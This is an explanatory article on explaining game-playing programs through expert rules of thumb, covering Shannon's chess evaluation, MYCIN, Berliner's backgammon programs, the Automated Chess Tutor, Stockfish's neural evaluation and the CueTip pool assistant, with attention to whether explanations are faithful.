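# Expert-written rules for explaining game-playing agents: explanation quality, coding effort and errors

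## Game-playing agents, expert rules and explanations

Computer programs play many games better than any person, but most cannot explain their moves. One remedy is to build explanations from the rules of thumb about good play that experts have long written down. For each rule, a programmer can write a small piece of code to measure how far the rule applies to a move. An explanation can then cite the rules that matter most for that move. Researchers have tried versions of this idea in backgammon, chess and, most recently, pool.

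*CueTip* (Memery, Denamganai and colleagues, 2025) presents the pool program, an assistant of the same name that suggests shots and gives reasons for them. In the paper's opening example, a player asks to pot a ball and leave the cue ball, the white ball that the player strikes, in a defensive position. CueTip proposes potting the yellow ball and bringing the cue ball to rest beside the blue one, where the opponent has little freedom. It explains, roughly, that the shot suits a player who trusts their ball control and wants to play defensively, that the speed and spin have to be just right, and that even a missed pot leaves the opponent in a difficult position.

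That advice is based on five rules of thumb. Three favour the shot because it is a chance to play safe, has both attacking and defensive value, and pots one of the player's own balls. The other two count against it because it needs sidespin and precise speed, which both make a shot harder to control. A language model turned the five rules into a few friendly sentences.

### How a program chooses a move

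A state is a description of the game at one moment that contains everything needed to continue play. In pool, the positions of the balls are enough, but a chess state needs more than the positions of the pieces. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) also includes whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (for castling), the last move (for en passant captures), and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move (for the fifty-move draw).

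A move takes the game from one state to another. A chess player chooses each move from about thirty options. In CueTip, five numbers define a pool shot: the cue's speed, its two angles, and the two coordinates of the point where the tip meets the cue ball, which determine the spin.

An agent is anything that returns a move when given a state. Memery and colleagues write this as a map π from the set of states X to the set of possible shots Θ. Shannon called this a "strategy", and current researchers often call it a "policy". Even a program that numbers the legal moves and always plays the first one is an agent.

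To predict the result of a move, a program needs a simulator, a function f that takes a state and a move and returns the next state. In pool, if the table is in state x and the agent π picks the shot π(x), the next state is f(x, π(x)). A chess simulator is trivial because the rules fix the result of every move, but a pool simulator has to calculate collisions, friction, spin and bounces off the cushions.

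None of this makes an agent play well. For that, most classical programs rely on an evaluation function, the part of the program that scores how good a position is. Shannon's example for chess was a weighted sum:

f(position) = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + w₃(a₃ − b₃) + …

Each a counts something White has, the matching b counts the same thing for Black, and the weight w is what one of them is worth. Shannon gave a king the weight 200, a queen 9, a rook 5, a bishop or a knight 3, and a pawn 1. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn has a weight of −0.5, and each legal move adds 0.1. A positive total favours White. The king's weight is large enough that checkmate outweighs everything else. Shannon based the formula on chess players' existing advice. The maxim that doubled, backward and isolated pawns are weak, for example, became the weight of −0.5, which he called a rough estimate. He also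 warned that such principles are only statistically valid, and that for each one there is probably a position that contradicts it.

An evaluation function alone badly misjudges positions in the middle of an exchange. If White has just taken Black's queen and Black is about to take White's, White's score includes nine points that will vanish one move later. Programs therefore add search. They generate the possible moves, the replies to each, and so on to some depth, then score the positions at that depth and work backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 or −6, so White plays the move that leads to +1. Searching to the end of the game is infeasible in chess, where Shannon estimated about 10^120 continuations from the starting position.

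Pool programs also search. PoolMaster, a tournament-winning program that CueTip can imitate, divides the table into a grid, tries many combinations of speed, angle and spin, and picks the shot with the best combined value for the current turn and later ones.

### Why a score is not an explanation

This calculation usually produces a recommended move, a line of expected play and a number. Sadikov, Možina and colleagues (2007), in *Automated Chess Tutor*, argued that such output is of little use to learners. Their example was a score of −0.39. Players can understand −3 as being behind by about the value of a knight, but no loss of material equals 0.39 of a pawn.

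Shannon's formula can give the same score to positions that call for different plans. Suppose White is a pawn down (−1), Black has an isolated pawn and White has none (+0.5), and White has one more legal move than Black (+0.1). The total is −0.4. If pieces and pawns are instead level in every respect but White has four fewer legal moves, the total is again −0.4. White should probably attack the weak pawn in the first position, but needs to free the pieces in the second. Search adds a further difficulty, because the score is for a position several moves ahead that may never arise.

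A player wants to know which terms add up to the score. Sadikov and colleagues gave an example of what a helpful program would write instead of −0.39: the player has the two bishops and the safer king, but these do not make up for two isolated pawns and a strongly placed enemy knight. A player can look for each of these features on the board and try to change it.

Scores have since become even harder for players to interpret. Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any human, evaluates positions with a neural network whose output depends much less on counting pieces. Its developers now scale the score so that 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning, based on games the program played against itself. Stockfish supplies evaluations and a best move, and websites add their own labels, such as "blunder" or "brilliancy".

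### Expert rules

The word "rule" can be confusing here because every game also has its own rules, which determine what is legal and who wins. In 3Pool, the simplified game that Memery and colleagues devised for CueTip, each player owns three of the six coloured balls and wins by potting all three. A player who pots the cue ball commits a foul and loses the turn.

An expert rule is a rule of thumb about good or difficult play, written by a human expert. In pool, for example, pocketing the cue ball is a foul called a "scratch", and advice to avoid positions with a high risk of scratching is an expert rule. The advice depends on the game's rule about fouls, but it is still only advice, and a strong player may take the risk if the shot is worth it.

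CueTip uses 29 expert rules from David Alciatore's 2004 textbook, *The Illustrated Principles of Pool and Billiards*. Each has a rule text and a rule function. The rule text, which Memery and colleagues write as R_i for rule number i, states the rule in ordinary language. The rule function, r_i, is code that takes a state and a shot and returns a number, the rule value, for how far the rule applies. In CueTip, the rule value lies between 0 and 1, so r_i : X × Θ → [0, 1].

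Rule 14, one of the simplest, is that a shot gets harder as the distances grow between the cue ball, the object ball (the one the player wants to pot) and the pocket. To turn this into a function, someone has to decide how to measure distance and what counts as far.

In CueTip's coordinates, the table is 1 unit wide and 2 units long. In this invented example, the cue ball is at (0.5, 0.5), the object ball is at (0.5, 1.5), and the target is the corner pocket at (1, 2). The cue ball travels about 1 unit and the object ball about 0.71, for a total of 1.71. One programmer might divide this by twice the diagonal of the table, about 4.47, so that no shot can score above 1, which gives a rule value of 0.38. Another might decide that 2 units is long enough for a shot to count as very hard and divide by 2, which gives 0.85. On the seven-step scale that Memery and colleagues use in one of their tests,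 0.38 counts as "moderate" and 0.85 as "high". Both functions are reasonable readings of the same text, but they would lead to different explanations.

CueTip's first 13 rules concern the value of a shot, and a high number means that the shot is good for the reason the rule's text gives. The other 16 concern difficulty, and a high number means that the shot is hard for that reason. Scratching appears in both groups, with rule 12 treating a low risk of it as a merit of the position and rule 22 treating a high risk as a source of difficulty. If the code follows the texts, a position with a high risk of scratching should therefore get a low number from rule 12 and a high one from rule 22.

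### Readable programs, and programs explained afterwards

If an agent follows a short list of if-then rules or a small decision tree, a person can find the reason for a move by tracing the path from the game state to that move. Saulières (2026) calls this intrinsic explanation in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers agents that learn from rewards. The alternative is post-hoc explanation, which somebody adds after the agent has learned to play, whether or not people can understand its inner workings.

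One way to explain an agent afterwards is to train a surrogate, a model that imitates another agent or predicts its results. Researchers generally want a surrogate that people can read. In the survey, Saulières lists 34 works that use a surrogate to stand in for an opaque agent's way of choosing moves, and 17 of them use a decision tree. CueTip's surrogate is less typical. It is a neural network that uses the 29 rule values to estimate how likely a shot is to lead to a win. Its inputs are in the expert's vocabulary, but a player could not read how the network combines them.

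An explanation is faithful if it names the considerations that determined the agent's choice, and plausible if readers find it convincing. Whatever the method, an explanation can have one of these qualities without the other.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to stop blurring the distinction between whether an explanation is convincing and whether it accurately describes a system's reasoning. The distinction applies to the pool shot. Any player would accept the remark that the cue ball ends up somewhere safe. But if the program chose the shot only because it pots a ball, and the safe position was luck, the remark would be true of the table but wrong about why the program chose the shot.

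This can happen easily when one component makes the decision and another writes the text. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people. It will produce similar explanations, with no guarantee that the deciding component worked that way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats the warning for current language models, whose fluent and persuasive explanations can hide the model's failures. Asking readers how good an explanation seems does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge its faithfulness would already have to understand the program, and so would hardly need the explanation. They are also wary of calling any system readable by design until somebody has checked, and they doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation exists. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation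 is, and in which cases.

### An older tradition

Explaining a program through experts' rules goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, which stored specialist knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections, grew to about 500 rules. Van Melle gives an example in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*: if an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. A doctor who wondered why MYCIN had requested some piece of information could type WHY, and the program displayed the rule it was trying to apply. Scott, Clancey and colleagues held in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that printing the rules could be a sufficient explanation, provided that they adequately showed why the program had acted. MYCIN generated the English version of each rule from the code it ran, so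 there was good reason to think these explanations were faithful. But Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, judged that they helped the people who debugged such systems but had limited value for most users. He drew on William Swartout's criticism that the knowledge needed for other kinds of answer was often missing or inaccessible.

Each rule in CueTip has an English text and a separate function that a person must write to match it. Memery and colleagues list this manual work and possible inconsistencies between text and code as limitations of their system. Using this approach to explain a game-playing agent therefore raises the questions of how good the explanations are, how much effort the coding takes, and what happens to an explanation when a rule's text and code disagree.

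## Explaining a move from the program's own evaluation function

The most direct way to explain a move through expert knowledge is to use the same code for playing and explaining. The program chooses a move by adding up terms based on expert knowledge, and the explanation lists the terms that decided the choice. This needs no surrogate, because the evaluation function already contains the reasons. An early example comes from backgammon, in which two players roll dice and race their pieces around a board, blocking and hitting each other's pieces.

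### A program with almost no search

*Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) described BKG, a program Berliner had written at Carnegie-Mellon University. In July 1979, BKG beat Luigi Villa, the new world champion, 7–1 in an exhibition match. Berliner still thought Villa was the better player and conceded that the program had somewhat better dice.

Two dice can fall in 21 ways, and a player can usually play each roll in about 20 ways, so looking one more turn ahead multiplies the number of positions by about 400. BKG did essentially no searching. It scored the position after each legal move and played the highest-scoring move. Berliner had chosen backgammon partly for this reason, because he wanted to study a program's knowledge separately from search. In chess, a search sometimes turns up a gain that nobody was looking for, so the final choice depends on what the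 search finds as well as on the program's knowledge.

BKG's knowledge was layered. The lowest layer held primitive observations, such as which points on the board hold two or more of a player's pieces. An opponent cannot land on those points, so several close together form a blockade. To measure the blockade, the program found the place from which an enemy piece would have the most difficulty getting past, and calculated that difficulty. Berliner reported that it took a good deal of experimentation to find a number that matched what players mean by blockading.

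The program then combined such concepts into one score:

V = A₁F₁ + A₂F₂ + … + AₙFₙ

Each F measures a feature of the position, much as Shannon's terms did. Shannon's weights were constants, which can only be right on average. Chess players keep the king in a corner while many pieces remain but bring it out in the endgame, so no single weight for a sheltered king suits the whole game. Berliner replaced most of the constants with the A's, which he called application coefficients. These weights depend on the position but change slowly from move to move. In chess, one of them would measure the stage of the game by the material left on the board. As the players trade pieces, the program would gradually give less weight to shelter and more to an active king.

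The shift from middlegame to endgame weights had to be gradual. If a program switches abruptly when one more piece leaves the board, it may refuse a good trade because its score looks better under the middlegame weights. Berliner called this the blemish effect and blamed it for occasional serious errors in earlier versions of BKG. The older version solved 45% of the problems it could attempt in an instruction book, and a later one with smooth functions and application coefficients solved 66% of the full set.

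### Turning a sum into reasons

A smooth sum is harder to put into words than a set of if-then rules. MYCIN could print the rule it was trying to apply, but in BKG every term adds something to the score of every move, and a list of dozens of numbers would not help a player. Berliner and Ackley (1982), in *The QBKG System*, described a version of the program that instead explains why one move is better than another. Whatever the two moves have in common cancels out, which usually leaves much less to explain.

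QBKG starts at the top of the tree of concepts, with the difference between the two moves' total scores. It then compares the moves on each concept that feeds into the total. If only one of those differences is significant, the program compares the moves on the parts of that concept. It continues down the tree until more than one difference is significant, and writes its comment at that level. The player would learn little more from a higher-level comment than that one move is better tactically.

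How large a difference must be to count as "significant" depends on the weights. Suppose a difference of 10 points in the total score is significant, and the tactical concept has a weight of 3. Each tactical point changes the total by 3, so a tactical difference is significant once it reaches 10/3, or about 3.3. Below that, QBKG calls the moves "about the same" in tactics. Between 10/3 and 20/3, or 10 to 20 points in the total, it calls one of them "somewhat better". The full scale has six grades.

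An invented example shows both steps. Move A scores 29 points more than move B. A is 9 points ahead on tactics, which has a weight of 3 and contributes 27 points, and 1 point ahead on position, which has a weight of 2 and contributes 2. Only the tactical difference passes 10, so the program breaks it down further. A gains 5 points from better chances of hitting an enemy piece and 4 from leaving its own pieces safer, which add 15 and 12 points to the total after weighting. Both are significant, so the program's comment describes A as somewhat better in hitting chances and in safety.

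The program can describe the same tactical difference differently depending on the position. When tactics has an application coefficient of 3, a move with a tactical advantage of 5 is "somewhat better". If the coefficient falls to 1, the advantage adds only 5 points to the total, and the program calls the moves "about the same". This is sensible because a player who is far ahead in the race should not hear about small tactical details that no longer affect the result.

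The grades bring back the sharp boundaries that Berliner had removed from the evaluation. They cannot harm QBKG's play, because the program uses them only to describe a comparison after scoring the moves, but they can make an explanation incomplete. Berliner and Ackley's sample commentary gave reasons for choosing between two moves but left out an extra risk, so a player could agree with all of it and still underestimate the move's risk.

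Berliner and Ackley reported that QBKG could analyse possible moves in a wide variety of backgammon positions. The best argument that its comments were faithful is that it based them on the same numbers it used to rank the moves, and it did almost no search that could have added other reasons for its choice.

### The Automated Chess Tutor

A chess program needs search, so its evaluation function mostly scores positions several moves ahead. Sadikov and colleagues built their tutor on Crafty, a strong free chess program. Crafty first calculates its main line, the sequence of best moves for both sides starting with the move in question. The tutor then treats the position at the end of that line as what the player is aiming for.

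Let v(x) be the list of values that Crafty's evaluation terms take in position x. The tutor calculates

d = v(x_end) − v(x_now)

and turns each changed term into a comment. If the white knights' centralisation and the white king's safety have both gone up, the raw comment is that the move aims to centralise the knight and make the king safer. Terms that have gone down become reasons against the move. Both positions have to be quiet, with no exchange under way.

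One of their examples is a 1994 game between Garry Kasparov and Alexei Shirov. Shirov, playing Black, moved a knight on move 16, and Crafty then scored the position as slightly better for White (+0.43). Crafty recommended a rook move instead, with a main line of eleven single moves leading to equality (−0.01). The changes along that line were as follows, with positive numbers favouring White.

| Change in White's favour | Points | Change in Black's favour | Points |
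|---|---|---|---|
| Black's bishop pair | +20 | King tropism (pieces near the enemy king) | −51 |
| Black's back rank | +12 | Pawn structure | −27 |
| Black's bishop and pawns on one colour | +12 | White's knight outposts | −15 |
| Mobility of White's bishops | +12 | White's back rank | −12 |
| Position of White's bishops | +10 | Centralisation of White's knights | −6 |
| Mobility of Black's bishops | +6 | | |

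Reading this out in full would make a clumsy comment with eleven parts, so a small expert system of about 25 rules edits it. Two of the authors, both titled chess players, helped to write the rules and set their thresholds. The system removes changes that cancel out, such as the two back-rank terms. It rewords comments whose literal meaning would mislead, including one about a bishop that is no longer on the board. It also combines small terms into ideas that players recognise. For example, it reports that Black has an active bishop pair if Black has two bishops and five terms for their position, mobility and other merits add up to at least 65 points in Black's favour.

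For the Shirov position, the edited comment is that Black has improved the pawn structure and the activity of the pieces, and White no longer has a strong knight, but Black has given up the bishop pair and White's bishop has improved. This is much closer to what a human teacher would write. But the comment omits the largest number in the table, the 51 points for king tropism, because tropism and king safety together did not exceed the 60 points that the rule requires to report an initiative against the king.

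That omission matters because the eleven changes add up to −39, in Black's favour, but without king tropism they would add up to +12, in White's. The editing made the explanation more readable but less faithful. The edited comment's measure of piece activity may still reflect some of the missing 51 points, but a reader could not tell that pieces near the king had turned the total in Black's favour.

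In QBKG, the high-level backgammon concepts were themselves part of the score. In the chess tutor, Crafty added up separate terms, and the expert system afterwards gave some of them a joint name, such as "an active bishop pair", which was not part of the score.

### How the main line can hide a mistake

Comparing the start and end of the main line works reasonably well for good moves, since the end shows roughly what the player can achieve. It works less well for bad moves. Sadikov and colleagues gave the example of a careless pawn move by White that lets a black knight settle on a strong square. Later in the main line, Black trades the knight for one of White's bishops, which breaks up the bishop pair and doubles White's pawns. The knight is gone by the end of the line, so the tutor would instead comment that the move lets the opponent eliminate the bishop pair and damage the pawn structure.

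The comment correctly describes the final position, but it does not tell the student that the mistake was giving the knight a strong square. Search follows the bad move with best play for both sides. A strong opponent soon exchanges one advantage for another, so the original weakness may disappear long before the line ends. If the student chooses different moves, the doubled pawns might never appear.

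Stopping earlier would help in this example, but no fixed length is right for every move. Sadikov and colleagues thought the right length depends partly on the student, since a beginner may need a comment on one move and a stronger player may want to understand the whole variation. They left the problem for future work.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, use a sample of positions instead of a single line. They have Stockfish play on from a good move and from a weaker alternative, branching into several plausible continuations each time, and keep twelve quiet positions for each move. An explanation must name something that is usually true after the good move and usually false after the alternative. In the example of the careless pawn move, the black knight would probably stay on its strong square in at least some continuations, so the explanation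 might identify the real fault.

Sampling does not remove accidental differences. In one chess example, Black had a pawn on d6 after the better move and not after the alternative, but the pawn had little to do with why one side stood better. Extra positions, in which the player starts with the good move but later plays badly enough to lose the advantage, made this clear. The pawn was still on d6 after the advantage was gone, so it could not be the reason for the advantage. A tutor that only subtracts one position from another does not make this check.

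### Comparing two moves

Sadikov and colleagues also began to compare the player's move with the best move available, to show what the player had missed. They called this part of the tutor highly experimental. Comparing moves had been the basic form of explanation in QBKG more than twenty years earlier, and researchers working on learning agents have since generalized the method.

Such an agent usually estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it expects after taking action a in state s. If the designer divides the reward into types, the agent can estimate one value for each type. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the resulting "reward difference explanation" as

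Δ(s, a₁, a₂) = Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂)

where each Q is now a list of values. As Saulières describes it, the explanation can take the form of a chart of what the agent gains and loses on each type of reward by choosing one action over the other. This is very close to what QBKG calculated at the top of its tree.

A long chart, like the tutor's eleven-part comment, gives too many reasons. Researchers shorten it to a "minimal sufficient explanation", the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The same method works on the Shirov table, where Black's gains total 111 points and Black's losses total 72. No single gain exceeds 72, but king tropism and pawn structure together give 78, so these two reasons form a minimal sufficient explanation. The tutor's edited comment has five parts but leaves out one of these two reasons.

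If the aim is to justify the chosen move, this is a better way of choosing reasons than a fixed threshold, because a 30-point advantage may be decisive when the disadvantages are small but matter little when they are large. QBKG's grades instead show how much better one move is in a particular respect. A student might well want both. Neither guarantees that the explanation mentions every important drawback.

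The comparison also depends on having values that mean something to people. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) describes a learning agent that uses such values. People supply the features, and the agent learns to predict how they will turn out after each action, then calculates the action's value from these predictions. The agent learns its own way of playing, but an explanation can still compare quantities that went into the choice. Lin, Lam and Fern found that such agents could learn effectively in three domains, including a complex strategy game.

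### Reasons from the decision, but not all of them

The main advantage of using the program's own evaluation function is that an explanation cannot easily include a reason that isn't in the function. If Crafty has no term for some idea, the tutor's raw comment will not mention it. Sadikov and colleagues noted that this could help programmers as well as students, because programmers can see how their engines evaluate a position.

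Such an explanation also gives a reader something to disagree with. In a 1991 game against Jan Timman, Nigel Short declined to win a pawn. The grandmaster John Nunn approved, because taking it would have given Black active bishops and reasonable drawing chances. Crafty rated taking the pawn higher. The tutor's comment was that White had won a pawn but Black had gained the bishop pair and improved the bishops. This is much the same trade-off Nunn described, but Crafty weighted it differently. A player who trusts Nunn's judgement can accept the tutor's description and reject its recommendation, which would be impossible with a bare score.

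But programmers keep a term in an evaluation function if it makes the engine stronger, whether or not a student would understand it. "King tropism" is useful to Crafty, though few players would think in those words. An engine may also spread one human idea over several terms. A weight may improve play because it corrects for something else in the program. Sadikov and colleagues thought that their tutor would do better with an engine that relied more on knowledge and less on search.

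Search is the more serious obstacle to faithfulness. Suppose a quiet king move is best because every other move allows checkmate. The main line after the king move might end with a better-placed knight and healthier pawns. If the tutor compared the start and end of that line, it would comment on the knight and pawns. Both do contribute to the engine's score for the final position, but the engine chose the king move because of the checkmates, which occur only in lines the tutor did not examine.

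BKG largely avoided this by not searching. That worked in backgammon, where dice greatly increase the number of positions to search, but it was never practical for the strongest chess programs.

### Neural networks replace the hand-written terms

For many years, a chess engine's evaluation function at least gave the tutor readable terms to use in explanations. Stockfish, the strongest of these engines, began to replace them in August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* contrasts the older evaluation, made of chess concepts "handcrafted by experts", with a neural network trained on the scores of millions of positions. The network added about 90 Elo points, enough for the new version to score about 63% against the old one.

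For a while Stockfish contained both a hand-written evaluation and a neural network. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021), which records a change to the program's diagnostic output, shows one position evaluated both ways. The hand-written evaluation is a table of named terms, including mobility, king safety, threats and passed pawns. White is ahead on mobility, but Black's threats and passed pawns count for more, and the final score is −1.00, or a pawn in Black's favour. The network puts White ahead by 1.54. It divides this score into a "material" part, which slightly favours Black, and a "positional" part, which more than accounts for White's lead but is not broken down into terms a player would recognise.

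Stockfish's developers removed its old evaluation in July 2023. It made up roughly a quarter of the program's code, and *Remove classical evaluation* describes it as "probably the best of its class". Removing it weakened the program by only about 2 Elo points. Version 16.1, from 2024, was the first release to evaluate positions entirely with neural networks.

People still influence the network's inputs. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and in September Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. But the network learns how to weigh and combine them, so a tutor could no longer find the reasons for the score by subtracting one list of named terms from another.

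Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, trained QUEEN, a language model connected to a neural chess network, to recommend a move and explain it. For one version, they generated training explanations from Stockfish's former hand-written evaluation. They ranked the changes in its terms by how much they contributed, and used templates to put up to three of them into words. After the first round of training, this version played at a rating of 2115, compared with 1782 for a version that started from explanations by a leading general-purpose language model. After four rounds, the ratings were 2497 and 2346.

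Hand-written chess knowledge can therefore still help to train a strong player, but using it to explain a player that chooses moves in another way is riskier. In the 2021 example, an explanation based on the old table would have contained sensible, well-worded reasons for thinking Black was ahead, when the network's evaluation favoured White.

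## Expert rules as the input to a learned copy of an agent

Stockfish no longer chooses moves with its old evaluation, so an explanation taken from that evaluation describes a different player from the one making the moves. One way to avoid this problem is to train a second player that judges moves only through expert rules, and to let it choose the moves. The second player learns from the original agent's experience, which doesn't require finding readable terms inside the original agent.

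Machine-learning researchers call a related design a concept bottleneck. The networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) first predict a set of concepts that people understand, then predict the answer from them. A person can correct a wrongly predicted concept and see how the answer changes. In CueTip, the bottleneck is a set of 29 expert rule functions. They turn a position and a shot into 29 numbers, which are the only input to the network that judges the shot.

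### The game and its shots

3Pool is a simplified form of nine-ball pool. The six coloured balls start in random positions, and a player who pots one of their own balls without a foul plays again. Fouls include potting the cue ball, hitting one of the opponent's balls first, and hitting nothing.

Five numbers define a shot: the cue's speed (0 to 5), direction (0 to 360 degrees) and elevation (0 to 90 degrees), and the two coordinates of the contact point (each from −0.5 to 0.5). Because these ranges are continuous, a pool program has to search them and can't list every option the way a chess program can list every legal move. It also has to allow for imperfect execution, which Memery and colleagues simulate by adding a random error to each shot.

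The textbook rules describe positions and shots. One of the 13 value rules favours keeping "insurance balls", which a player can pot from almost anywhere on the table. Another favours breaking up clusters. The 16 difficulty rules cover large cut angles, balls in the way, and shots in which the cue ball must hit a cushion first, among other things. Some rule functions depend on the shot's outcome, so CueTip simulates the shot before calculating those functions' values.

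### Learning what the rule values are worth

Ranking shots requires a way to combine their rule values. For example, a shot might score 0.8 for safety but also 0.9 for a difficult cut angle. Shannon chose the weights in his chess formula himself, whereas CueTip's surrogate learns from simulated games how the rule values relate to winning.

The surrogate learns to predict how often PoolMaster would go on to win after a particular shot. Memery and colleagues describe it as mimicking an agent such as PoolMaster, but it does not learn to reproduce PoolMaster's shots. Each training sample starts with a shot that PoolMaster picks for some position, and the rule functions produce the 29 values for that shot. The simulator then plays the shot M times, with a different random error each time. From each resulting position, PoolMaster plays N games to the end, and the program records the proportion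 that player 1 wins. The program sorts the resulting M win rates into n equal bins to form a histogram. The sample consists of the 29 rule values and the histogram.

In this invented example, M is 8, N is 10 and n is 5. The eight noisy versions of the shot lead to win rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Half of them fall in the top bin (0.8 to 1), a quarter in the next (0.6 to 0.8), none in the middle one, and an eighth in each of the bottom two. From the lowest bin to the highest, the histogram is

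p = (0.125, 0.125, 0, 0.25, 0.5)

Multiplying each share by the midpoint of its bin and adding the results gives an expected win rate of 0.675. A second shot that leads to a win rate of 0.7 every time has almost the same expected win rate, but its whole histogram lies in one bin. A single average would not show that the first shot usually works very well but occasionally goes badly wrong, while the second is dependable.

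In the example, each sample takes 80 games to produce. At that rate, the 2,500 samples Memery and colleagues used to train the surrogate network would require 200,000 games. The trained network can estimate a histogram from the rule values without any further games. It is small by current standards, with six layers of 256 units.

Different shots can have the same 29 values. Suppose that PoolMaster wins 90% of games after one such shot and 10% after another, regardless of the random errors. The network receives the same input for both, so if they are equally common in the training data, its best prediction is that a high and a low win rate are equally likely. The predicted spread therefore mixes uncertainty about the player's execution with uncertainty caused by information missing from the rules.

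The training samples also contain only shots that PoolMaster chose. When CueTip searches for a shot, it applies the network to many others, including some PoolMaster would never play. The network's estimates for these could be poor. The main evidence that they are good enough is how well the surrogate plays.

### From a request to a shot

A player makes a request in ordinary language, such as "I am feeling defensive, find me a defensive shot". CueTip passes this to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, along with the coordinates of the balls and a list of which ones the player needs to pot. The model returns a proposed sequence of events rather than a speed or an angle. For example, the cue ball hits the blue ball, the blue ball hits a cushion, and the blue ball falls into the bottom left pocket. Each event is one of three kinds: two balls collide, a ball hits a cushion, or a ball enters a pocket.

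This division of labour made sense for the language models of the time. The University of Edinburgh (2025) described them as unable to say whether the white ball could pot the pink without touching the red, even with a full description of the table. Three of CueTip's authors are on the team that gave this description. Their project, PhysDom, aims to let experts encode the rules of a physical system for a language model to reason with. In CueTip, the simulator handles the physics.

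CueTip then searches for a shot that produces the proposed events. It uses simulated annealing, which makes small random changes to a trial shot. It keeps the changes that help and, especially early on, some that do not, which makes it less likely to get stuck on a mediocre shot. After each change, the simulator lists the events that the shot causes, and CueTip compares them with the proposed events. If the cue ball hits the blue ball and the blue ball hits a cushion but then stops short of the pocket, the first two events match. The search also penalises extreme speeds and angles.

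The language model attaches two labels to each proposal: a strategy (offensive, defensive or none) and a difficulty (easy, medium, hard or none). A component called the tuner then adjusts each candidate shot to maximise

expected win rate + v_s + v_d

where v_s is a score for strategy and v_d is a score for difficulty.

To calculate v_s for a defensive request, the tuner adds up the values of the rules that Memery and colleagues classed as defensive and subtracts the values of the offensive ones. For an offensive request, it does the opposite. In an invented example, safety is the only defensive rule and potting the only offensive one. Shot A has an expected win rate of 0.70, a safety value of 0.2 and a potting value of 1. Shot B has an expected win rate of 0.55, a safety value of 0.9 and a potting value of 0. If the player asks for a defensive shot, A scores 0.70 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.10 and B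 scores 0.55 + 0.9 − 0 = 1.45, before the difficulty score. B scores much higher although it is less likely to win the game. A clear request for a style of play can outweigh the surrogate's expected win rate because that rate cannot exceed 1, while v_s can, as it is a sum over several rules.

The difficulty score depends on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

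The dependable shot in the earlier example has an entropy of 0. The riskier one has an entropy of 1.75 bits, out of a possible 2.32 for five bins. The tuner calculates

v_d = H_max − |h_shot − h_label|

where H_max is the highest possible entropy, h_shot is the entropy of the predicted histogram, and h_label is the average entropy of training samples at the requested level of difficulty. The score is highest when the shot is as unpredictable as the label requires.

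Unpredictability is an imperfect measure of difficulty, though. A shot after which PoolMaster nearly always loses has very low entropy and would count as easy, although its low expected win rate counts against it in the total. A shot that is simple to play can also have high entropy because the rule values miss something important about it. The 16 difficulty rules affect this score only through the network, so CueTip can choose a shot as "easy" and then give several reasons why it is hard.

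In one published example, a player asks for a trick shot. The language model labels the request as offensive and hard, and CueTip finds a long shot off several cushions with an expected win rate of 0.34. A request for a bounce off the left cushion specifically would not work, because the event list does not distinguish between cushions. Memery and colleagues point out that such an event could be added without retraining the surrogate, which does not take the event list as input.

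Finally, the language model writes the explanation. It receives the shot, the positions of the balls, the events, the rule texts, and grades from "none" to "extremely high" for how far each rule applies. Its instructions are to write no more than ten lines, as if to a curious student, to explain pool terms, and to leave out rule numbers.

### What the explanation leaves out

The language model receives a value for how far each rule applies, but not how much each rule contributed to the expected win rate. Suppose a shot has a value of 0.9 for a difficult cut angle, and reducing this to 0.1 would hardly change the network's prediction, while a small change in the shot's safety value would change it a great deal. Because its input shows that the cut angle is extreme but not how little it affects the prediction, the language model may build a plausible but unfaithful explanation around it.

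*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar system designed with this risk in mind. A surrogate produces a description of an agent's behaviour, and a language model turns it into an explanation. The prompt instructs the language model to explain the network's policy "rather than formulating its own rationale", because language models tend to assume what an agent should be doing. CueTip's rule values make it harder for the language model to invent facts about a shot, but it still chooses which of those facts to present as reasons.

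One way to test whether an agent uses its concepts is to change a concept's value and see whether the agent's choice changes. *Prism* (2026) reports such a test on a Go agent with a concept bottleneck, which assigns a concept to each position and chooses its move based on that concept. In 500 positions, the experimenters replaced the concept with each of five others, and the move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. They also made the agent play random legal moves whenever a particular concept was active. For one concept, active in only 15.4% of positions, this cut the agent's win rate against the program GnuGo from 100% to 51.8%. For 60 other concepts, the win rate fell by less than 5%.

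Memery and colleagues do not report a test of this kind, but they calculated how rule values correlate with potting rates. Obstructing balls, collisions with several balls and bounces off several cushions had the strongest negative correlations. This suggests that the functions measure some of what makes a shot difficult, but it does not show which rules determine CueTip's choices.

CueTip avoids a common weakness of concept bottlenecks. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) explains that training usually rewards a network for making each concept recoverable from its own part of the network. That part can also carry other useful information, and in the worst case it could encode the entire input. A reader would then think that the answer depended only on the named concept when it also depended on hidden information. CueTip's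 rule functions are ordinary code that stays the same while the surrogate learns, so training cannot add extra information to them. However, the network also cannot make up for anything the rules leave out.

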